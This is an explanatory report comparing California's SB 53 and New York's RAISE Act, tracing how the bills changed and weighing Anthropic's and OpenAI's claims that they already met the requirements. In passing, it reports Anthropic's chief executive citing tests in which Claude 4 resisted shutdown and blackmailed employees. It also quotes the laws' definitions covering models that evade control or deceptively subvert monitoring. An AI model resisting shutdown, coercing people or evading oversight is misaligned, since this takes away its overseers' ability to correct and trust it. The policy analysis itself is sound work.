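# Frontier AI developers' claims that they already met the requirements of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

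## What the two laws require and what developers had already promised

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. New York's legislature then rewrote it to resemble SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish how they deal with severe risks, follow what they have published, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

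Some developers said they already did much of what the laws required. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made this claim most plainly and was also the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. OpenAI argued that commitments it had signed elsewhere should count as compliance. Yet parts of the industry fought both bills, which is hard to explain if the laws only asked companies to carry on as before. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill in the week of the final votes, and that the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless it was amended. In New York, the Senate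 sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, announced the signing as a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Gounardes was describing his own victory, but nobody disputes that parts of the industry fought the bill.

Both bills changed a good deal along the way, so a company's claim to meet "the requirements" means little without a date attached.

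### Who the laws cover, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

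New York now uses the same two thresholds. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, copies California's definitions almost word for word. It also limits the law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state.

The risks in question are extreme ones. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

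- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activity, falls in share value and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form do not count. Neither law covers discrimination, privacy or ordinary product defects.

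### The duties

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased model weights (the trained model's numerical parameters, which a thief would need to run it). The developer must also explain how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

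Neither law sets a standard for what a framework must contain under these headings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols", publishing them, and then having to follow them. A company that already had a voluntary safety framework could therefore reuse much of it. The legal change is that once the framework is in place, a developer that departs from it breaks the law, whereas before it broke only a voluntary commitment.

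New York's wording is slightly more demanding. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that legislators bargained for those words. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, which seems right. "In detail" could matter more, because it gives the state a basis for challenging a thin framework.

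Every frontier developer must also publish a second document, a transparency report, before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Several developers already published system cards with their releases, describing each model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Both laws accept a system card as the report if it contains the required information. This is a form of deemed compliance, in which a company that meets one requirement is treated as having met another.

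Both states also require large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer may set another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's new AI office must agree to the change. The summaries stay confidential.

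Incident reporting is the duty with the sharpest difference between the states. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

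California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours, counted from when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report under the first item if nobody was hurt, although most security teams would consider it very serious.

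Under both laws, a developer can satisfy this reporting duty by declaring that it intends to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The state may designate only documents whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. The provision covers only incident reporting, and a European code or private agreement does not qualify.

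Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and large frontier developers also may not mislead the public about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

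Only California's law protects whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

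New York has a registration system that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a current section of the state's business law, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three contact persons, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. Large developers also share the cost of running the office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can add duties without a new statute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update the law's definitions.

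The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the New York office can add $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The million-dollar fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident still breaks the law, but it can't be fined under these clauses.

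### How the bills changed

Company statements about the two bills run from the first drafts to the final texts. Four versions matter most.

| Version | Companies with the main duties | Strongest provision | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 after the committee vote of July 2025 | Large developers, with a revenue threshold of $100 million | Independent audits from 2030 | $10 million |
| SB 53 as amended on 5 September 2025 and then signed | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Duty to comply with one's own framework | $1 million per violation |
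| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE as amended in March 2026 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Duty to comply with one's own framework, and registration | $1 million, then $3 million |

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by Senator Scott Wiener, and convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener intended SB 53 to put that report into law. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter by adding the audits, and approved it. Later amendments removed the audits and narrowed many other provisions. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. Developers would also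 no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

Some of these changes may predate the amendments of 5 September, which usually get the credit for all of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the September text with the one it had approved in July, so its list covers every change made between the two. A bill analysis from the California Legislature still used the older term "safety and security protocol" but already included the $500 million threshold, which suggests that the threshold came first. Either way, a company commenting in July 2025 faced a bill with mandatory audits and fines ten times as high as those in the mid-September version.

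An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The enacted law lowered it to 50.

The RAISE Act changed more, because it started as a different kind of law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed in June 2025, required a large developer to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damage. It also provided that a developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if doing so would create such a risk. Under that text, a company could publish an honest framework, follow it fully, and still break the law by releasing a model that was too dangerous.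 If the attorney general sued, a court would have made the final decision on whether the risk was unreasonable.

The June text also required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and to give state officials an almost unredacted copy of the safety protocol on request. Developers would have had to report the theft of model weights or the critical failure of a technical control within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. Because the text used a company's spending on computing rather than its revenue to decide who was covered, it would have applied to heavily funded start-ups with few sales and, as City & State noted, to companies in countries such as China, where developers tend to have lower revenue.

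Hochul objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She first offered the sponsors a near copy of SB 53. They won back the 72-hour deadline, the stricter wording on frameworks and the new office, but not the ban on deployment or the spending test. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", while the headline of the report that quoted him described it as "watered down". The headline is more accurate on the point that mattered most to developers.

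Hochul signed the June text in December 2025, with an agreement to replace it. Gounardes introduced the replacement, S. 8828, on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. Praise or criticism of "the RAISE Act" from that winter can therefore refer to either version. As agreed in the talks, the final text replaces the June article with a new one that has no ban on deployment and sets the lower fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact after the amendment, but the act as a whole changed far more, because the ban was the only provision that could have kept a model off the market.

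In May 2026 Gounardes introduced another bill, listed in Legilist's *S 10456*, that would have the New York office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. It went to committee that month. If it passed, developers in New York would no longer write their own standard from scratch.

### What developers had promised before

In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York adopted the same finding with a few words changed. The existing practice rested on several sets of promises, which different companies signed at different times. A company's signature is not evidence that it did what it promised.

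The first set dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised internal and external security testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights, and public reports on what their systems could and could not do. These promises resemble much of the later transparency report, but they include no deadline for telling a government about an accident.

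At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks, to define thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. These promises are close to the frontier AI framework in the two state laws, but they go further in one respect, because neither law as it now stands sets a point at which a developer must stop. The deployment ban in the June version of RAISE came closest, though it would have left the judgment to a court instead of letting developers set their own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do.

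The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the state laws in its detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety and security chapter calls for a written framework, a report on each model and the reporting of serious incidents. Developers submit these mainly to the European Commission's AI Office, whereas the American laws require them to publish the framework and the transparency report.

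Anthropic and OpenAI made a narrower promise in August 2024, when they agreed to give the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models for testing before and after release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators and to state how far they were involved in assessing each model, but do not require it to give any evaluator access.

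## The view that the laws write existing practice into law

Anthropic and the sponsors of both bills argued that the laws would require practices that leading developers already followed or had promised to follow. If so, the companies had little to fear from either law, and the public would gain some assurance that the practices would continue.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after Wiener narrowed the bill. The company listed the bill's requirements, from published frameworks to whistleblower protections, and wrote that they "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". As examples from its own work, it cited its system cards and its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework which explains how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it adds as models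 improve. It added that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft "have adopted similar approaches".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same case to KQED. He said SB 53 forces companies to be open about how they measure catastrophic risks and what testing they do, which "Anthropic actually already does". He pointed to Claude 4, which Anthropic's researchers had seen resist shutdown and blackmail employees during tests earlier that year. He said Anthropic had done this testing while remaining "a profitable and fast-growing company", and he thought other large developers could do the same.

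The argument's first premise is that the practices exist, and independent evidence supports it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in the December 2025 edition of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve included Anthropic and the three rivals that Anthropic named. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish such a policy under the Seoul commitments. The practice was therefore common among the leading developers, but well short of universal among the companies that had promised it.

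This view implies that the burden of compliance is small, because a company that already has a framework and publishes system cards can adapt both to SB 53. Amodei's remark about growth only partly supports this inference. Anthropic had been refining its policy since 2023, and a developer with less developed procedures would have more work to do.

Anthropic then argued that the practices might not last, because without SB 53 developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A company that publishes alarming test results, or delays a release to run more tests, may lose customers to one that does neither. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers' voluntary commitments had sometimes weakened over time without clear justification.

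A common legal duty would remove that advantage, because every large developer would have to disclose. Anthropic called this "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". It made the point again when it published its SB 53 compliance document in December 2025, writing that the law ensures that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable".

The reasoning is coherent, but the claim that the burden is small holds only for a time. If competition makes disclosure harder for companies, a law that forbids them to stop disclosing becomes more burdensome too. SB 53 could therefore burden Anthropic very little in 2026 and a good deal in a later year when the company would rather disclose less. Anthropic's argument implies this, since a rule that never made a company act against its short-term interest would not protect against competitive pressure.

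### The sponsors' argument

The bills' sponsors also said the bills codified what companies had accepted, although they usually spoke of commitments, whereas Anthropic spoke of practices. The week after the legislature passed SB 53, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made voluntary safety commitments. His office wrote that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

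Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, had used nearly the same words about the same four companies two months earlier, when it welcomed the amendments of 9 July. Under those amendments, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general. The description stayed in use after mandatory audits were added and after they were removed, so it is a poor guide to what any particular version required.

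It was also incomplete. SB 53 did codify much of what companies had promised, but it also requires developers to report incidents in which a model's deceptive behavior materially increases catastrophic risk. In the same release, Wiener's office called this a "world-first requirement."

In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Gounardes, went further, writing that the act "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing. He wrote that its purpose was to ensure that no company had an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its safety plan. Rinehart (2025) quoted Bores in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* to dispute him. The bill Rinehart described was still before the legislature and included regular third-party audits and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, neither of which is in the law today.

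Bores continued to make this argument after the bill passed. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, he told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". He also told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill largely replicated the White House and Seoul commitments, such as safety plans and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In August 2025, the two sponsors said in a joint statement that the RAISE Act was feasible because Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had chosen to sign the EU Code of Practice (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*).

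Bores gave the fullest version of the competition argument in an opinion article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He imagined a Company A that spends six months on safety testing and a Company B that spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months for the next model, then to two, then to one. He compared the bill to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms and other businesses, which in his view had "formalized what responsible companies already do" without driving Wall Street away.

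His example fits the bill that passed in June 2025 better than New York's final law. That bill's deployment ban would have let the attorney general challenge a company that tested too little. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act sets a minimum amount of testing. Company A could cut its testing to one month and comply with both laws, provided it rewrote its framework first, justified the change publicly and reported its results honestly. The laws would let outsiders see the race but would not stop it. Anthropic was more careful, promising a level playing field only for disclosure.

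Bores also told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that companies' failure to honor the spirit of their White House promises prompted the bill. He said they were not running the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards. That is a good reason to put the promises into law, but it is hard to reconcile with his earlier assurance that the bill would require few changes, because a company that skips safety checks would have to start doing them. Both statements can be true only if most developers kept their promises and a few did not, and Bores did not say which developers had kept them.

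### Three different claims

People who say that developers already met the laws' requirements may mean that developers did the same kind of thing that the laws require, that they met every requirement, or that the laws would cost them nothing. A published safety framework is enough to show that a company does the same kind of thing, but showing full compliance requires checking each duty against what the company did. Even a company that passed that check could face new costs, because it would have to document its compliance and could be fined for a mistake that previously had no legal consequence.

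| Statement | Text under discussion | Same kind of thing? | Every requirement met? | Little or no cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, endorsement, September 2025 | SB 53 as narrowed | Yes, for itself and rivals | Implied by the wording, but not by the examples | Not addressed |
| Amodei to KQED, September 2025 | SB 53 as narrowed | Yes, for testing and disclosure | Not claimed | Affordable for a growing company |
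| Anthropic, compliance announcement, December 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | Yes, for itself and "responsible labs" | No, only "much of" its new framework | "Achievable" |
| Office of Senator Scott Wiener, September 2025 | SB 53 as passed | Yes, as promises | No, one duty is a world first | Not addressed |
| Bores, quoted by Rinehart, June 2025 | RAISE before it passed | Yes, for the vast majority of companies | Nearly | Few changes needed |

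Among developers' statements, Anthropic's endorsement comes closest to a claim of full compliance. Read literally, "these requirements" covers everything in the list before it, including incident reports to the state within 15 days, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, whistleblower protections and fines for violating one's own framework. Some of these could not have been existing practice. California had no system for receiving such incident reports until SB 53 created one, and a company cannot impose state fines on itself. Anthropic's own examples, the Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards, correspond only to the framework and the transparency report. The endorsement is best read as saying that Anthropic already followed the central disclosure practices.

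Amodei's "already does" claim was narrower. It covered measuring catastrophic risks, testing for them and being open about both, but he did not mention incident deadlines or whistleblower channels. By December, Anthropic was more cautious, writing that "much of" its compliance framework reflected "an evolution of practices" it had followed for years. That wording suggests the earlier practices differed somewhat from the framework, and only comparing the documents with the law can show by how much.

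None of these statements shows that compliance is free. Amodei's point about growth means that Anthropic could afford its safety work, not that the law added no costs. The more confident claims about cost came from outside the companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, thought the drafters of the June RAISE text were "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of Illinois's SB 315, a later and stronger bill, as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. The endorsements are reasonable evidence of what those two companies expected, though a company may also back a law that raises its costs because it wants the law's effects. They provide little evidence about developers that endorsed nothing.

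The same caution applies to what Anthropic wrote about Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It was describing its competitors' conduct from outside, and the endorsement contains no statement from any of them. METR's count confirms that all three had published safety policies, but not that they followed them or would meet each duty in SB 53. Anthropic was also trying to get the bill passed, so it had an interest in presenting it as the industry norm. Its later reference to practices that "responsible labs already voluntarily follow" is weaker evidence than it looks, because any developer that did not follow them could be left out of the responsible group.

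### The limits of Anthropic's support

Anthropic was less favorable about the RAISE Act when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had given feedback on the bill and still had "some concerns". Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported his comments alongside calls for a veto from the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, though Clark's post did not call for one.

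He complained that some key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", which made it hard to know how to comply, and that a developer with a deficient safety plan might get no chance to correct it before the state took action. He also argued that the definition of a safety incident was so broad, and the 72-hour deadline so short, that companies would report too much and lose sight of the serious cases. He warned that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, "a real risk to smaller companies". He wrote that state bills should focus narrowly on transparency, and that ideally the whole country would have a single rule.

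Bores replied that much of this was misleading. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, and he called it scaremongering to suggest that courts would impose the largest fines for small infractions. He said financial firms already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and RAISE would require only a short initial report. He rejected a right to correct violations before enforcement, saying it would leave the attorney general "effectively toothless". He added that Clark's comments seemed to omit the public safety threats Anthropic had so often stressed.

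Bores was largely right about small companies, since only a very well-funded start-up could have reached the spending threshold. Clark had a better case on incidents, because the June text could require a report when a technical control failed and nobody was hurt, and companies could reasonably disagree about when such a failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. His complaint also matters for the claim of existing compliance, because a company that finds a bill's definitions too unclear to know how to comply cannot credibly say that it already complies. Clark did not say that Anthropic already complied with the June text, and the company does not appear to have said this at any other time.

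Anthropic publicly expressed support for RAISE around the signing in December, about a week after *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (Axios, 2025) reported Hochul's plan to bring the text close to SB 53. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both expressed support and thought it helpful for two large states to have similar laws. Sarah Heck of Anthropic said that the laws "should inspire Congress to build on them" (Ha, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, 2025).

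The amended act resolved only some of Clark's objections. It defines an incident much more narrowly and lowers the fines, but the New York State Senate's text keeps the 72-hour deadline and gives developers no general right to correct a violation before the attorney general sues. Anthropic still backed it. When the company endorsed SB 53, it had said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. New York's amended law goes further than California's on both points. Anthropic's third concern, that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, applies equally to both laws.

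Anthropic supported state laws as a second choice to federal regulation. Its endorsement of SB 53 said that the federal government was the best place to regulate frontier safety, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had explained this position in a June 2025 New York Times essay opposing a ten-year freeze on state AI laws that Congress was considering. *In 10 years, all bets are off* quoted his reason, that the freeze would leave "no ability for states to act and no national policy as a backstop". The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that he wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and that a national transparency standard could then supersede them. Clark repeated that test for state laws almost word for word in his post on RAISE.

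Anthropic also disliked detailed mandates. Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, because precise testing requirements would quickly go out of date. He preferred SB 53, which left the choice of tests to developers, although he thought it could go further. When Anthropic claimed that SB 53 matched existing practice, it was therefore partly describing the kind of law it was willing to support.

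By June 2026, Anthropic wanted more than the state transparency laws it had supported, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compared it to the regulation of cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A year earlier, he would have let a national transparency standard replace the state laws. According to Rozen's Reuters report, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), the company now asked Congress to leave those laws alone unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, and also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models.

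Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED in July 2026 that the 2025 laws were "a really important start" but that self-reporting was no longer enough for the most powerful systems. Anthropic has since backed a Massachusetts bill whose AI provisions OpenAI opposes, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI asked Massachusetts legislators to consider a requirement closer to Illinois's.

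## The view that other commitments should count, and what Google, Meta and others said

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI told California that its commitments to the European Union and the US government already covered much of what the state was considering, and that the state should accept them as compliance. The other large developers said less, mostly about whether they liked the law rather than whether they already met it.

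### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Governor Newsom about state rules for frontier models. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), did not name SB 53, but he plainly had that bill in mind. It was then before the legislature in its stricter July version, which required audits.

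Lehane pointed to OpenAI's announcement that it intended to sign the EU Code of Practice, which he wrote "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He also pointed to its agreement to work with CAISI, the federal testing body, to evaluate its models' national-security-related capabilities. He therefore asked the state to consider developers compliant either "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code or when they enter into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

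This was a request for deemed compliance. Had Newsom agreed, OpenAI's signature on the Code would have counted as compliance, and nobody in California would have needed to ask whether OpenAI met the bill's requirements. The factual claim behind the request was modest. "Similar to many" allows for California requirements with no European counterpart, and it describes the Code's contents, not OpenAI's conduct. Lehane did not write that OpenAI already published everything the bill would require, or that it already had the whistleblower channels the bill called for.

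OpenAI (2025) published the letter a day later with a post that repeated the request. In the post, OpenAI described the Code as one "which we also signed", although Lehane had mentioned only an intention to sign in the letter. OpenAI also warned that about 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of state rules. In the letter, Lehane asked the state to exempt smaller developers and wrote that OpenAI would consider being the first company to sign a "California Approach", another voluntary commitment, built on the European and federal standards.

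### The case for accepting other commitments

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, confirms the overlap that Lehane described. It found that the rules converge on disclosure, on identifying dangerous capabilities and on measures to prevent catastrophic outcomes. Nearly all of them also require protection for model weights. A developer that had documented all this for the European Commission would repeat much of it for California.

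Small differences between the rules can cause more difficulty than the repetition. CSIS noted that incident deadlines differ between New York, California and the EU Code. A security team dealing with a single incident would have to work out which definitions the incident met and which deadline came first. With one accepted standard, the team would not have to do this.

Lehane also argued that CAISI and the Code have the capacity for reviews and tests "that a state simply cannot do", including those that need sensitive information and national security knowledge. He has a point about the most dangerous capabilities. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs information that governments keep secret, and a state emergency office is unlikely to have it.

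He added that states should "encourage and incentivize" developers to work with the best-equipped agencies. This could have been the best argument for his proposal, though he gave it only a sentence. An agreement with CAISI can give outside evaluators access to a developer's models. A company reluctant to allow such testing might have agreed to it in exchange for relief from state duties, and the public might then have gained a check that SB 53 does not provide.

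The expertise argument has a weakness, however, because SB 53 did not make California responsible for testing models, with or without its audits. Federal testing would have been a useful addition to the bill, but it would not have served the same purpose as a public framework or a report to the state.

### Why signing is not complying

Under Lehane's wording, signing the Code would have satisfied California even if the company then fell short of it, so the state's attorney general could not have acted against a signatory that broke its promises. Only the European authorities could have done so, and they are concerned with models offered in Europe. A developer could have released a model in California, held it back from Europe and still counted as compliant in both places. Lehane could have avoided much of this by asking the state to accept compliance with the Code instead of a signature.

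The federal route was even weaker. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot fine a company or block a release. The agreements cover testing and do not require a developer to publish a framework, report incidents to a state or protect whistleblowers. Lehane joined the two routes with "or", so an agreement with CAISI alone would have satisfied every state requirement, including those unrelated to testing.

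The other main gap is publication. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the EU Code obliges its signatories to develop safety frameworks and model cards "but not publish them in full". SB 53 depends on the published documents because they let employees, journalists and rivals compare a company's conduct with its framework, and without audits the state has few other ways to learn of a breach. They could do little of this with a framework that only EU regulators had read in full.

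Transformer concluded that Lehane wanted a "free pass" for companies that followed looser guidelines. That description is fair for the CAISI route but less so for the Code, because a company that followed the Code would still have done much of the work California wanted, even if Californians saw less of it.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, attacked the company's sincerity instead. He called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as keen on federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal AI regulation, and he suspected that its real aim was to reduce the number of bills. OpenAI's motives don't settle whether California should have accepted its proposal. But Brundage did identify a practical problem, which is that Congress had passed no comparable law, so the only federal commitments available in 2025 were voluntary agreements.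 OpenAI has since published a blueprint for federal legislation, so his complaint about missing principles no longer holds.

### What SB 53 adopted instead

The legislature kept a small part of the idea by letting the state designate equivalent federal rules for incident reporting. A developer that declares that it intends to use this option must then comply with the federal rules, as Morrison Foerster (2025) noted.

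| | Lehane's proposal, August 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What can replace the state's rules | The EU Code or a parallel framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A designated federal law, regulation or guidance document |
| Which state duties it replaces | All of them | Incident reporting only |
| What the developer must do | Sign | Declare its intention and meet the federal standard |
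| Who decides that the standards match | Nobody, once the developer has signed | The state |

The last two rows address the objection that signing is not the same as complying. The first row excludes both commitments OpenAI had relied on.

SB 53 also addresses duplicated work by requiring each framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer can therefore take the framework it wrote for the EU Code, add whatever is still needed to cover California's ten subjects, and publish the result. This removes much of the repetition that Lehane complained about while still making the framework public. It doesn't resolve conflicting deadlines for reporting incidents, and the federal route can help with those only where a suitable federal document exists.

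### OpenAI after the laws were signed

OpenAI welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. According to Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, the company had not endorsed the bill, but it told news outlets it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". It added that the law, if implemented correctly, would let federal and state governments cooperate on AI deployment. OpenAI was praising the part of the law closest to its own request, and its description was generous because the federal route covers little of the law. It did not claim in that statement that it already met the requirements.

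Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had opposed the bill before then. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), apparently a blog's copy of a Politico report, said OpenAI and Meta "did not publicly oppose" it. Government Technology called the two companies "among the largest and most vocal opponents". *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

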